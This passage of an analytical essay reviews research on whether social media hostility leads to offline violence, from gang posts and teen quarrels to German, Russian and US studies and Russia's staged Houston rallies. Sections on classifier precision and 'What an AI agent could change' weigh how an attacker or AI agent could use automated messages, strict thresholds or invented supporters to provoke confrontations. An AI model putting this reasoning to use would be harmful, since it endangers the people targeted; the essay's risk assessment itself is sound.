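Some of the most menacing posts were attempts to avoid a fight. A 20-year-old whom Stuart calls Tevin posted several pictures of himself with a large pistol. He didn't own a gun, so he had borrowed one for the photographs, and he spread them over a week so that rivals would believe he was armed for longer. Another young man, Junior, posted aggressive messages to discourage attacks while he was trying to stay out of trouble, and a court lengthened his probation because of them. In Stuart's view, the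 court got the meaning of the posts backwards by treating them as evidence that Junior wanted to fight. A classifier trained to treat threats as a sign of coming violence would make the same mistake.

Stuart distinguished three kinds of challenge. In one, a young man publicised old pictures or other evidence that a rival was not as tough as he claimed. In another, he dared the rival to attack and then publicised the refusal. The kind most likely to lead to violence was a filmed confrontation with a rival who was away from his gang. According to Stuart, the risk of retaliation depended on how much evidence the target would need to refute the challenge.

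The difference between these challenges is less useful for prediction than it seems. By the time a video of a confrontation is public, the two people have already met in person, so the video may help predict retaliation but not the first encounter.

According to Stuart (2024), social media merges audiences that used to be separate. The rules of respect on the street once depended on meeting people face to face in particular places, so a young man could behave one way in front of rivals and another way at home or at school. Online, all these people see the same posts, and rivals can easily expose inconsistencies in how he presents himself. This helps explain why challenges are so common, and why so many of them are about reputation rather than plans to hurt somebody.

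### How quarrels between teenagers become fights

Elsaesser, Patton and colleagues studied how arguments on social media turned into offline fights among a broader group, adolescents in poor neighbourhoods of Hartford, Connecticut. The teenagers often described the original disputes as petty. Tech Policy Press' *Study of teens finds social media features escalate online conflicts* lists four platform features that the researchers found made the disputes worse: comments, livestreams, shared pictures or videos, and tagging. These features often mattered more than how serious the original disagreement was.

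Each involves an audience. Nearly a quarter of the focus group participants blamed Facebook Live for escalating conflicts, according to UConn Today's *How Social Media Turns Online Arguments Between Teens Into Real-World Violence*. One 17-year-old recalled a cousin who told another girl to come to her house and fight on a livestream. Many of the viewers probably lived nearby, and three of them drove to the house to film. The teenagers thought a friend could best calm things down in person, away from the audience. A friend who tried this online could become the next target.

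If the audience is what matters, the opening insult may be little help in predicting a fight, because it comes before anyone knows how many people will watch, whether they live close by and what they will shout. An observer who followed the quarrel as it developed would know more but have less time to use that knowledge. The interviews can't show how much more, because they concentrate on quarrels that escalated. People have less reason to remember arguments that didn't escalate, and without those nobody can calculate how often an argument becomes a fight.

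In London, much of the escalation happened out of public view. In *Social Media and Offline Violence*, Babic, Williams and Luker (2026) compared the daily share of violent content in London's posts on X with police-recorded violent crime from September 2024 to April 2025 and found no relationship. They did find a same-day association between misogynistic posts and recorded violence against women and girls, but this citywide pattern does not identify the individuals involved.

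Babic and colleagues also held interviews and focus groups with 46 people, including young people, teachers and youth workers. Participants described disputes that spread through group chats, direct messages and apps whose messages disappear. X was not the main platform for most of the young people, so social media may still have had an influence despite the lack of a relationship there. Someone limited to public posts would have missed much of what was going on.

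One of their cases shows how much can depend on chance. A 17-year-old had been in a dispute for about five years, and other people's posts had kept it going. There was no particular tension in the days before the attack. Then he ran into his rival in the street, and the rival and a friend tried to stab him. Somebody following the dispute online might have known for years that the two were enemies, but couldn't have known from the posts that they would meet that day.

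### Why rare fights produce so many false alarms

Surveys of violence can seem to contradict Stuart. The Youth Endowment Fund's *70% of teens see real-life violence on social media, reveals new research* (2024) describes a survey of 10,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales. Sixteen percent said they had committed violence in the past year, and 64 percent of those said social media had played a role. Abt, Patton and Richardson write in *Social Media Fuels Community Violence. Prevention Needs an Upgrade* (2026) that many, if not most, rivalries between potentially violent people have an online component.

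These figures give the probability that social media was involved, given that there was violence. Predicting a fight requires the probability of violence given an online quarrel, which can be tiny even if every fight begins online. Abt and colleagues say that most of what young people at risk do online is harmless or at least nonviolent.

"Social media played a role" can also mean many things. A study of 22,801 violent crimes in a Maryland county, *Lower social vulnerability is associated with a higher prevalence of social media-involved violent crimes*, counts apps for dating, ride-sharing and selling goods as social media. A robbery that began with an online advertisement could therefore count as involving social media even if nobody had quarrelled.

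As with hostile posts, precision depends on the base rate, which is how often an event happens in the whole population. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 hostile exchanges lead to a physical incident, and that a classifier catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It will flag 90 exchanges that lead to an incident and 49,995 that don't. Its precision, the share of all 50,085 flagged exchanges that lead to an incident, is therefore 0.18 percent.

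This is a very good classifier by the standards of the research. Its AUC would be 0.925, slightly better than Liu and colleagues achieved on the easier of their two tasks, and they were only predicting comments. In general, if b is the base rate, r the share of real cases caught and f the share of other cases wrongly flagged:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

When b is very small, this is close to (r/f) × b, which here is 18 times the base rate. A flagged exchange is therefore 18 times as likely as an average one to end in a physical incident, but the probability is still small because the base rate is so low.

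Nobody knows how often hostile exchanges lead to violence, and 100 in a million may be too low. In the Youth Endowment Fund's survey, 16 percent of teenagers had committed violence, and social media played a role for 64 percent of them, or about 100 in every 1,000 teenagers surveyed. If each teenager had 20 hostile exchanges a year, which is only a guess, and each of those 100 committed one such act of violence, about 5,000 exchanges in a million would have led to violence.

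The rate is higher still when people are already face to face. In *The Interplay of Perceptions and Conflict Behaviors during Disagreements*, teenagers kept daily diaries for two weeks about arguments with the person they were dating. They reported using physical violence in 5.1 percent of 434 in-person disagreements. These couples were already in the same place when they argued, so the figure is probably far too high for online quarrels.

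| Hostile exchanges that lead to a physical incident, per million | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (the example) | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% |
| 5,000 (a guess from the teenage survey) | 4,500 | 49,750 | 8.3% |
| 51,000 (in-person arguments between teenage couples) | 45,900 | 47,450 | 49% |

The same classifier could thus be wrong almost every time or right about half the time, depending on whom it is applied to. Someone who already knew that two people lived near each other and had fought before would have a much higher base rate than someone searching all of Instagram. But that knowledge would come largely from outside the quarrel.

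### Who pays for a false alarm

At a precision of 0.18 percent, more than 99 of every 100 flags are wrong, so the tool would be close to useless for most people trying to prevent violence. If an outreach worker spent one hour on each of the 50,085 flagged cases, the work would take about 25 years full-time, and only 90 of the cases would be real incidents.

Wrong interventions can also do harm, as in the case of Junior's probation. Patton and colleagues cite another case in New York, where police misread gestures on Facebook and arrested more than 100 young Black men, some of whom had nothing to do with the crime under investigation.

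The harm from a false warning depends on what the person preventing violence does with it. An offer of counselling does little damage if it goes to someone who was never going to fight, and a platform can slow down comments on a post without accusing anybody. Neighbours and relatives who see a quarrel online may also judge it better than a classifier can. Research by Jeffrey Lane, a communication scholar at Rutgers, found that community members used what they saw on social media to calm conflicts and even prevent gun violence (Rutgers, 2022). But it would be hard to defend police or courts acting on a warning that is nearly always wrong.

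Low precision is less of an obstacle to someone trying to cause a fight than to someone trying to prevent one. At 0.18 percent precision, only about one flag in 556 is correct, so acting on flags is worthwhile only if the value of reaching one real case outweighs the burden of about 556 attempts. For prevention, each attempt can take an hour of an outreach worker's time or lead to a wrongful arrest. An automated message costs very little to send, and a malicious person may not care about upsetting 555 people who were never going to fight.

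Missed cases also matter less to such a person. The local experts in Chicago had reason to fear overlooking a threat, because somebody might die. Someone who wants any fight at all loses nothing by missing most of the possible ones, and can therefore use a much stricter threshold. Suppose a stricter version of the classifier caught only 10 of the 100 real cases but wrongly flagged just 1 in 10,000 of the other exchanges. It would flag about 110 exchanges, with a precision of about 9 percent.

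However, false alarms carry some risk for the attacker, because anyone approached by mistake might report the account, warn the other person or keep the message as evidence. If one in a thousand reported it, the chance of at least one report over 556 contacts would be about 43 percent. Whether a report would stop the attacker depends on how quickly the platform reacted and how easily the attacker could open another account. The attacker would also have to find out who the people behind the accounts were and where they were.

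The 90 real cases that make up the 0.18 percent would also have happened without the attacker. The attacker needs people who would fight only if provoked, and a classifier trained on ordinary fights doesn't identify those people.

Some of the 49,995 false alarms might be exchanges that a provocation could turn into a fight. Possibly almost none are, since many people who exchange insults online live far apart or, like Tevin, are posting in order to be left alone. The studies of Instagram, Chicago, Hartford and London observed quarrels without provoking anyone, so they cannot show how many more fights a deliberate attempt would produce. Low precision alone therefore does not rule out this misuse.

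## Does online hostility cause offline violence?

It would be unethical to spread hatred in some towns and not others and then count the assaults, so economists have looked for chance events that approximate this experiment, such as an internet outage in one German town but not the next. Most studies find that social media led to some additional violence, but the estimates vary enormously, and the effect often appears only where hostility was already strong. The studies also measure the effect of general social media use, not of attempts to start a particular fight.

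### Why correlation misleads here

Facebook activity about refugees and attacks on refugees both jumped in Germany at the start of 2016, after the widely reported sexual assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve. In Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen suggests that the news from Cologne may have caused both increases. If the news led some people to post and others to attack, the two would rise together even if no attacker read a post, so the timing doesn't by itself show that posts lead to attacks.

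Violence also causes posting, as the St Kilda rally did. *Digital Aftershocks* (NYU Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025), published after the assassination of the American conservative activist Charlie Kirk, examines how violent extremists use platforms to respond to political violence and exploit it. A town with an active far right will also probably have more hostile posts and more attacks, whether or not the posts cause any of the attacks.

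To separate these explanations, a researcher needs something that changes how much social media people see but has no other connection with violence.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in 4,466 German municipalities between January 2015 and February 2017. To measure how much anti-refugee material was circulating each week, they counted posts containing the German word for refugee on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. For local exposure, they used the share of each municipality's population that had been active on that page. Without its control variables, their equation was:

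A = βUP + M + W + error

A is the number of attacks in a municipality in one week, relative to the number of refugees there. U is the share of people active on the AfD page, and P is the number of posts that week. M accounts for any permanent difference between municipalities, and W accounts for anything that affected the whole country equally in that week. β is positive only if attacks increase more in places with many AfD page users when the number of posts goes up. News from Cologne that raised attacks equally everywhere therefore couldn't produce a positive β.

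Müller and Schwarz found that anti-refugee posts on Facebook led to more attacks on refugees in Germany. Between a week with few such posts and a week with many, attacks rose more in municipalities with many users of the AfD's Facebook page than in those with fewer. The difference was about 35 percent of the average rate of attacks.

Online hostility and the attacks could still have shared a trigger. The news from Cologne may have provoked a stronger reaction in towns with an organised far right, and those towns probably had more people on the AfD page. Müller and Schwarz controlled for votes for the AfD and for a neo-Nazi party, and their result changed little. They also found a weaker link in weeks when the European football championship, the Brexit vote or Donald Trump's election drew attention away from refugees. That fits their explanation, although the football may also have reduced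 attacks directly by keeping some potential attackers occupied.

The study's best evidence comes from technical failures. In 313 cases, a municipality had a severe internet outage in a given week, and attacks in those weeks were about 70 percent below the average. In the eight weeks when Facebook itself had major outages, attacks were about 40 percent lower. These failures had nothing to do with Cologne or local politics, so a shared trigger can't easily explain the results. Reverse causation can't either, because if attacks merely led to posts, cutting off Facebook would reduce the posts and leave the attacks unchanged.

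However, the 70 percent figure depends on very few attacks. Across the whole dataset there was about one incident for every 149 municipality-weeks, so 313 municipality-weeks would normally contain about two. The measured drop could therefore reflect only one or two fewer attacks. Müller and Schwarz tested for chance by randomly assigning 313 imaginary outages in each of 500 trials. Only about 3 percent of these trials gave a stronger result for the interaction between outages, posts and AfD users. Coincidence is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect remains just as uncertain.

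The outage estimate is also suspiciously large, at more than five times the Facebook effect it is supposed to cancel. Müller and Schwarz explain that an outage cuts people off completely, while β only compares places with more and fewer AfD page users. This could be right, but an estimate based on so few attacks could also be far too large by chance. The Facebook outages have a different weakness. They affected the whole country at once, so anything else unusual about those eight weeks could have contributed to the 40 percent drop.

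Cowen was criticising an earlier draft, but several of his objections also apply to this one. As a check, Müller and Schwarz replaced AfD page users with users of Nutella's Facebook page, a measure of Facebook use unrelated to politics. Cowen points out that they had only 21,915 interactions with that page across 4,466 municipalities, or about five each. He also notes that Müller and Schwarz told the *New York Times* that the Facebook effect accounted for about a tenth of anti-refugee violence. This is much less alarming than the newspaper's headline figure of a 50 percent increase where Facebook use was high.

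Two thirds of the incidents involved damage to refugees' homes, which needs only one willing party and a known address, so most were not confrontations between two hostile sides. Müller and Schwarz found no statistically significant link for incidents at demonstrations. They concluded that the more violent crimes drove the whole result, but their estimates don't really support that.

| Type of incident | Number recorded | Approximate size of the Facebook effect, relative to the average for that type | Statistically significant? |
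| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damage to refugees' homes | 2,226 | 30% | Yes |
| Assault | 534 | 45% | Yes |
| Incidents at demonstrations | 339 | 35% | No |
| Arson | 225 | 45% | Yes |

The percentages are based on the same comparison as the overall figure of 35 percent. For demonstrations, the estimate is about as large as for everything else, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 15 percent to a rise of about 85 percent. The German study therefore provides very little evidence about whether Facebook made trouble at demonstrations more likely.

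### A law against hateful posts

In 2017 Germany passed a law, known as NetzDG, that allowed fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that failed to remove hateful posts promptly. This was a much milder change than an outage, because people could still use Facebook and Twitter. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) found that, after the law passed, refugee-related tweets by AfD followers became about 5 percent less toxic, and those by the most toxic quarter of users became 19 percent less toxic.

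Anti-refugee incidents fell by 1 percent more in municipalities with one standard deviation more AfD followers per head. In a separate test, the team compared Germany with an average of 21 other countries, weighted to match Germany's earlier record of hate crime, and estimated that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year.

The main weakness is that refugee arrivals had already slowed by the time of the law, so attacks might have fallen fastest where the far right had been most active even without it. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found similar trends before the law in places with many and few AfD followers, which makes this explanation less likely. The comparison with other countries assumes that the law was the only relevant change specific to Germany.

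The 1 percent figure is far smaller than the 70 percent from internet outages. The two aren't directly comparable, because the law removed only some hateful material and the 1 percent is a difference between places, not the total effect. Even so, these two studies of the same country, by largely the same researchers, would lead to very different estimates of how much violence a given amount of online hostility causes.

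### VK and hate crime in Russia

VKontakte, or VK, is a Russian social network similar to Facebook. Pavel Durov launched it in 2006 while he was an undergraduate at Saint Petersburg State University. The first users were mostly his fellow students, whose friends and relatives in their home cities joined early too. As a result, cities that happened to have sent more students to the university at that time still had more VK users years later.

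Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, used the number of Durov's fellow students from each city to isolate the part of VK use that came from this accident. Some cities might always send more students to Saint Petersburg and differ in other ways, so the team controlled for the number of students from each city in older and younger cohorts. They used hate crime records for 2007 to 2015 from SOVA, an independent Russian organisation.

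On average, the researchers found no consistent effect of VK on hate crime, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one. The effect depended on how nationalist a city had been before VK existed, measured by its 2003 vote for Rodina, a xenophobic party. A 10 percent increase in VK use led to 21.7 percent more hate crime where Rodina had its highest support, but had close to no effect where Rodina had its lowest.

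The figure of 21.7 percent calls for some caution because the equation assumes that the effect changes linearly with Rodina's vote share. The largest estimate therefore always falls at one end of the scale, where there may be few cities to check it against. SOVA might also have heard about more crimes in cities where people discussed them on VK. If so, the effect should be strongest in small cities with few newspapers, but it grew when the team excluded small cities. The team also found no similar pattern in hate crimes from 2004 to 2006, before VK could have influenced them, though the records for those years are incomplete.

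Bursztyn and colleagues also object that the hostile posts in the German study might affect which day an attack takes place without changing the total number of attacks. The Russian figures are less open to this objection because they cover nine years. But timing alone could still matter for an offline confrontation, which requires both sides to be present at once.

### Parler, Twitter and unrest in the United States

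The American studies measure something closer to a clash between groups. *Born for a Storm* (Karell, Linke and colleagues, 2023) compared activity on Parler, a social network popular with the hard right, with hard-right unrest from January 2020 to January 2021. It used areas larger than counties, each built around a town or city. *Hard-Right Social Media Activities Lead to Civil Unrest* (American Sociological Association, 2023) reports that 10 percent more Parler activity in an area predicted 0.04 percent more unrest events per head in the following month.

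This is a very small effect. If the same ratio held for larger changes, doubling the activity on Parler would increase unrest by about 0.3 percent, or roughly six events on top of the nearly 2,000 that the earlier version covered. One of those 2,000 was a fistfight in Stone Mountain, Georgia, between counter-protesters and far-right militia members who had come to defend Confederate statues.

Karell and colleagues compared each area with itself over time and removed national trends. But Parler use was not randomly assigned. A local dispute over a statue could make people post more in July and fight in August, even if the posts did not contribute to the fighting. They report that placebo tests and quasi-experimental analyses supported the main result, but the central estimate is still an association.

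Müller and Schwarz studied anti-Muslim hate crime in the United States using an accident in how Twitter spread, similar to the one involving Durov's university. Twitter first became popular at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas, in March 2007, and visitors took it home with them. In *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*, Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis and confirmed that one standard deviation more Twitter use was associated with a 32 percent rise in hate crimes.

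Akhtar and colleagues also found a stronger relationship in urban areas, but a weaker one when they weighted counties by population. These results are hard to reconcile, since most Americans live in urban areas, and they suggest that the 32 percent figure is sensitive to how one averages the counties. The replication also can't show whether counties that sent people to a technology and music festival differ from others in ways that affect hate crime.

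For a master's thesis at the Paris School of Economics, Gylfason (2022), in *From Tweets to the Streets*, used the festival to study protests between January 2020 and November 2021. The arithmetic shows how this kind of study works. One additional festival-goer from a county went with about 5 percent more Twitter use there and about 13 more demonstrations. If the festival-goer affected demonstrations only through Twitter, then:

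effect of 1 percent more Twitter use = 13 / 5 ≈ 2.6 demonstrations

Gylfason's unrounded estimate is 2.75 more demonstrations for a 1 percent increase in Twitter use. The average county had only 11 demonstrations, so this would be a rise of a quarter, which is hard to believe of a typical county. The estimate describes the places where festival-goers lived, which probably included many large cities with far more than 11 demonstrations. Gylfason also warns against generalising it too far.

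More Twitter use led to more protests of nearly every kind, including two-sided protests, where opposing groups demonstrated in the same place at the same time. Two-sided protests didn't become a larger share of the total, so hostile groups met more often only because there were more protests overall.

Gylfason did find an increase in the share of protests at which someone other than the government attacked peaceful protesters or tried to suppress them. With 1 percent more Twitter use, such cases rose from about 30 to 31 in every 10,000 demonstrations, an effect he calls "minuscule". The increase came entirely from cases involving groups rather than lone individuals, so the finding depends on only 64 of the 177 cases nationwide. He tested several kinds of trouble at protests, and this was the only one whose share clearly increased, so it could be a chance result.

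In a follow-up paper also called *From Tweets to the Streets*, Gylfason (2023) found that Twitter disproportionately increased protests involving militant, radical or hateful groups. In a survey, people in counties with more Twitter use were also more willing to justify violence against others.

### When access reduces violence

Social media can also make violence less likely. Gylfason describes a worldwide study in which Fergusson and Molina (2019) used Facebook's release in new languages as a natural experiment. When Facebook became available in a language, protests increased where people spoke it, but violent conflict decreased. Fergusson and Molina suggest that protest gave people an outlet for discontent that might otherwise have become violent. They also think Facebook reduced violence by making it more visible, because the decrease was smaller in countries with a freer press, where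 violence was already easier to see.

Time online also replaces other activities. Müller and Schwarz cite research by Dahl and DellaVigna (2009) on violent films, which can make people more aggressive in laboratory experiments but reduce violent crime outside the laboratory, apparently by keeping people occupied. Arguing on Facebook could reduce violence in the same way, although the German outages suggest that this was not the dominant effect on attacks on refugees.

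### Persuasion, norms and coordination

Social media could increase violence by persuading people to hate a group. It could also convince people who already hate the group that others agree with them, or help them find each other and act together. These mechanisms differ in how much an outsider could influence them.

The best evidence for persuasion comes from Russia. In 2018, Bursztyn and colleagues gave more than 4,000 people in 124 cities a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Some lists included a statement about disliking certain ethnic groups, and the difference between the average answers showed how many people agreed with it without revealing any individual's view. About 38 percent agreed, while 33 percent admitted this when asked directly. With 10 percent more use of the social network VK, agreement measured through the lists rose by 9.5 percent, but the share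 who admitted it when asked directly didn't increase. Hostility can therefore grow in a city without people expressing it more in public.

The German law seems to have worked without changing attitudes towards refugees. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that active social media users' attitudes did not improve in a survey that questions the same people repeatedly. The law might not have been in force long enough to persuade people. The Russian survey measured attitudes more than a decade after VK began, so it doesn't show how much a campaign of a few weeks could achieve.

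Karell thinks a change in perceived norms explains the Parler results better. In SSRC's *Online Extremism and Offline Harm*, he argues that people who were already considering violence came to see it as more acceptable because they saw so many others approve of it. The Charlottesville experiments also suggest that believing oneself to be in the majority matters.

In the Russian survey, by contrast, people in cities with more VK users were less willing to admit to xenophobia, perhaps because they also met more people who strongly opposed it. Parler's users mostly shared one political outlook, whereas nearly everyone in Russia who used a social network was on VK. People may therefore sense general approval only in a community that rarely hears from its opponents.

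Several studies support the idea that social media leads to violence by helping people coordinate. The effect of the German law was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, the effect of VK was also stronger for group attacks, and the small effect in Gylfason's thesis came from groups alone. Coordination would also explain the effect of the German outages better than persuasion does. As Cowen argues, people are unlikely to lose their hatred because they can't use Facebook for a few days, but they might not hear where others are meeting.

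But coordination can't be the whole explanation. VK also increased ethnic hate crimes by people acting alone, and Karell and colleagues found very little talk of coordination on Parler. The planning might have happened in private messages, which they would not have seen.

### What an AI agent could change

These studies measure the effect of ordinary social media use on whole cities over weeks or years, whereas an AI agent would try to influence particular people. A direct message might affect its recipient more than a page they scroll past, so the averages could understate the effect of targeting. But people on VK and the AfD page mostly heard from friends, neighbours and a party they supported, and may pay much less attention to a stranger.

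Even a large average effect wouldn't allow anyone to produce a confrontation in a chosen town on a chosen day. By Müller and Schwarz's figures, an average German municipality had an anti-refugee incident about once every three years, so an increase of 35 percent would add roughly one more every eight years. Across thousands of municipalities, that is still a serious public problem.

An agent could probably influence coordination more easily than long-held opinions, because telling people about a gathering takes much less effort than convincing them to hate someone. But the German and Russian results came from people who were already willing to attack and only needed to find each other. An agent could help them do that without making anyone else willing to join. It would help least where they already had their own channels, as the Parler users may have had.

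An AI agent could also try to make hostility look more common than it is, since one system can write as many posts as a crowd. The Parler study gives some reason to expect this to have an effect, but its users saw approval from people they already identified with. None of these studies tested whether invented supporters have the same influence, or what happens when the audience discovers they are invented. Experiments on whether AI can persuade people to act are more informative about these questions than research on whole regions.

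The conditions that made the largest difference were local and often old. Rodina's voters were already nationalists three years before VK existed. Müller and Schwarz cite Voigtländer and Voth (2012), who found that German towns where people attacked Jews during the Black Death were more likely to see pogroms in the 1920s, almost 600 years later. An agent could not create such a history in a few weeks of posting.

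An AI agent could not have caused more than a million refugees to arrive in Germany, or the events in Cologne. It could only have acted after such events, when the AfD, its supporters and thousands of other users were already posting about them. The agent's posts would have added little to what people were already seeing, and researchers would have struggled to tell whether those posts had any effect.

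## Have people started street clashes from behind a screen?

People have deliberately tried to arrange a clash a few times. In the best documented attempt, in May 2016, staff of the Internet Research Agency working online from St Petersburg brought two hostile groups to the same street in Houston. The agency was a Russian company that paid its staff to pose as Americans on social media. This was an influence operation, meaning a coordinated and deceptive campaign to change what people believe or do.

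Houston was unusual. Several of the agency's other events drew a handful of people or nobody, and the largest drew a crowd that was already marching. The far more violent riots in England, Northern Ireland and France since 2024 grew out of local events, and there is little sign that covert accounts started any of them.

### Two rallies outside an Islamic centre

The agency ran a Facebook page called Heart of Texas, which promoted right-wing causes and Texan secession, and another called United Muslims of America. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2019 that Heart of Texas eventually had more than 250,000 followers and United Muslims of America more than 325,000. Heart of Texas called a rally against Islam for noon on 21 May 2016, outside the Islamic Da'wah Center in Houston. United Muslims of America called a rally in support of the centre for the same time and place. The agency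 spent $200 on advertising the two events.

No more than a dozen people came to the rally against Islam and as many as 100 came to oppose it, according to a University of Texas study described in *Researchers reverse-engineer 2016 Texas protest organized by Russian Internet Research Agency* (Hendrix, 2021). According to the San Antonio Current, some of the dozen wore "White Lives Matter" shirts, and they objected to a new library at the centre that they wrongly believed was publicly funded. The two groups shouted at each other while police stood guard, but nobody was physically violent. Nobody from Heart of Texas appeared.

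Richard Burr, who chaired the Senate committee, told a hearing in 2017 that Russian trolls had encouraged both sides. Some Houstonians disagreed. Chris Martin, a counter-protester, told the San Antonio Current that he had never seen the event posted by United Muslims of America. A friend had invited him to a different event, which a Houston resident had created with the same name, time and place.

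Other evidence supports Martin. The Texas researchers' interviewees also said that existing activist networks had organised the counter-protest in response to the Heart of Texas page. Local Muslims already knew about the rally by 9 May, twelve days before it, when the Houston chapter of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, publicly asked the FBI to investigate a bomb threat posted on the rally's page (CAIR, 2016).

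So the agency's Muslim page may have drawn very few of the 100 people who came to defend the centre. But the agency still helped cause the confrontation, because the local activists were responding to a rally it had called. Without that rally, they would have had nobody to oppose on 21 May. Since they came in response to it, the agency needed to mobilise only one side.

The counter-protest also depended on the rally attracting real people. None of the people the researchers interviewed could verify who ran the Facebook pages. But Hendrix writes that they recognised neo-Nazis among those who had said they would attend, and this persuaded them that the rally was worth opposing. An event page with only invented supporters would have given them less reason to come.

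Nobody has established whether the dozen would have rallied that month anyway. The researchers interviewed 14 people, including counter-protesters, local organisers and journalists, but none of the dozen. Several of the interviewees thought Donald Trump's campaign had already emboldened white nationalists in the city. The agency almost certainly set the date and place of the confrontation, but it did not create the hostility.

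One counter-protester later learned of the Russian role when he saw himself in a photograph on the front page of the *New York Times*. He laughed about it and said the event's origin didn't seem to matter, because he had gone to oppose hateful people.

### What the $200 leaves out

The $200 covers only the advertisements, so it understates what the operation cost. The wider Russian project that funded the agency had a budget of more than $1.25 million a month, some of which paid for work aimed at Russians and at countries other than the United States. By July 2016 the agency's American department had more than 80 employees. Two of its staff had toured nine states, including Texas, in 2014 to gather intelligence. The Senate Intelligence Committee describes building up the pages and their followers as "painstaking and deliberate" work.

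The $200 is therefore closer to the cost of one more event for an organisation that already has a large audience. A person starting with no followers would also have to pay to build an audience. An AI agent might do much of that work for less than 80 salaries, but it would have to keep its accounts open long enough to gain followers.

Even with its large audience, the page drew only a dozen people, about one for every 20,000 of the 250,000 followers it eventually gained. That ratio understates the response, because the page had fewer followers in May 2016 and many of them lived far from Houston. But even if only 5,000 could easily have reached the centre, fewer than one in 400 of those came. In the Dutch study of the peace movement, about one sympathiser in eighteen went to the demonstration.

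The agency also managed without detailed knowledge of who hated whom. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Social Media Influence in the 2016 US Elections* (2017), Facebook's general counsel testified that the agency had aimed its advertisements at broad locations and interests, and had not used Facebook's tool for targeting lists of specific people. His testimony also suggests that the agency advertised casually, since it spent less than $3 on half of its advertisements and Facebook never showed a quarter of them to anyone.

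In Houston, the hostile people identified themselves by responding to a public event, so a system that could profile every angry person in Texas would have helped the agency little at this step. The agency's difficulty was that hardly anyone who saw the appeal acted on it.

### The agency's other events

The Houston event was one of at least 130 that the agency promoted through 13 Facebook pages. The Senate Intelligence Committee counted about 62,500 Facebook users who said they would attend one, or roughly 480 per event. But one event in New York drew 16,000 such responses. If it is among the 130, as seems likely, the others averaged about 360.

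Online pledges to attend were a poor guide to turnout. In August 2016 a page called Being Patriotic, with about 216,000 followers, called for pro-Trump flash mobs across Florida, and hundreds of Facebook accounts pledged to attend. Bellingcat's *Florida Trump Flash Mobs Organized by the Russian "Troll Factory"* (2017) matched photographs and videos to the advertised locations and counted eight supporters in Pensacola, eight in Fort Myers and fifteen in Spring Hill. It considered it quite likely that turnout was negligible at many of the other sites.

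| Event | Response online | Turnout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twin Falls, Idaho, against refugees | 48 interested | Four said they went; no other sign that it took place |
| Florida, for Trump | Hundreds of pledges | 8 to 15 at three sites with photographs or video |
| Pittsburgh and Philadelphia, for Trump | Not known | No evidence that anyone came |
| Houston, against Islam | Page eventually had 250,000 followers | About 12, and up to 100 opponents |
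| New York, against Trump | 16,000 said they would attend | 5,000 to 10,000 |

The figures for Twin Falls come from International Business Times' *Russia 'used' Facebook to organise anti-immigrant, anti-Muslim rallies in the US*. Bellingcat describes the event as cancelled, so the four people who said they went may not have attended a rally. *Why Pittsburgh is mentioned in the Mueller report* (Lindstrom, 2019) reports that the city had no record of a permit request or notice for the day of the Pittsburgh rally. A listing for the event misspelled the city's name. A third Pennsylvania rally, in Scranton, drew a small crowd, but one of its organisers later couldn't remember how it had come about.

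Special counsel Robert Mueller reached a similar view of the rallies as a whole. He found that some attracted "few (if any) participants" while others drew hundreds, according to The Hill's *Mueller identified ‘dozens’ of US rallies organized by Russian troll farm*.

The agency appeared to do much better in New York, but many of the people who marched there would probably have gone to somebody else's event if it had not created one. On 12 November 2016, four days after the presidential election, thousands of people marched from Union Square to Trump Tower at an event that the agency's page BlackMattersUS had organised. According to The Hill's *Thousands attended protest organized by Russians on Facebook*, this was the fourth anti-Trump rally in a row in the city. The marchers had also come to protest against Trump, not to meet a rival group.

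The agency also tried to join confrontations that other people had already arranged. White nationalists had planned a 2016 rally at Stone Mountain in Georgia, and conflict with counter-protesters seemed certain. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Watchdog* cites an investigation suggesting that the agency used a fake news site to stir up the counter-protest and contacted its organisers. In Washington in 2018, activists opposing a white nationalist rally found that a Russian operative had helped set up their shared Facebook event. Facebook removed the event, and the activists objected that they had been doing the organising themselves. Both confrontations would very likely have gone ahead without the agency.

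If Houston is the only confrontation that the agency itself called, its success rate is about one in 130. That is a poor estimate of how often such attempts work, because most of the 130 events were ordinary one-sided rallies that weren't meant to bring opponents together. If the agency attempted what it did in Houston only three or four times, its success rate would be one in three or four. The turnout figures are more informative, because every rally needs people to come. They suggest that a page with a six-figure following could usually draw very few people to an event it had invented.

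### Paying people to provoke

An organiser who can't persuade strangers to act can pay them. The Russian news outlet RBC, which the Senate Intelligence Committee cites, estimated that the agency spent about $80,000 to support 100 American activists, who organised 40 protests. That is about $2,000 per protest, ten times what it spent on advertising in Houston. The activists generally didn't know who was funding them, and they held real protests over issues they cared about.

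Governments have used hired or forged provocations against ethnic and religious groups since long before social media. The Senate report describes how the KGB, the Soviet security service, forged letters to sixty Black organisations in the United States with invented details of atrocities by a Jewish group. A series of incidents in Paris from 2023 to 2025 appeared to have a similar purpose, but relied on people who travelled to the city.

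In October 2023, three weeks after the Hamas attack on Israel, vandals stencilled blue Stars of David on buildings in and around Paris. Police arrested a couple from Moldova. The French foreign ministry accused a Russian network of spreading photographs of the stars through more than a thousand fake accounts. In May 2024 another group painted red hands on the city's Holocaust memorial, on a wall honouring people who rescued Jews. In October 2025 a Paris court convicted four Bulgarians of involvement and sentenced them to between two and four years in prison, one in his absence.

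In September 2025, people left pigs' heads outside nine mosques in the Paris area. Later that month, Serbia arrested 11 of its citizens. Its interior ministry accused them of leaving the heads and of throwing green paint at synagogues and the Holocaust memorial, and said they had acted on instructions from a foreign intelligence service.

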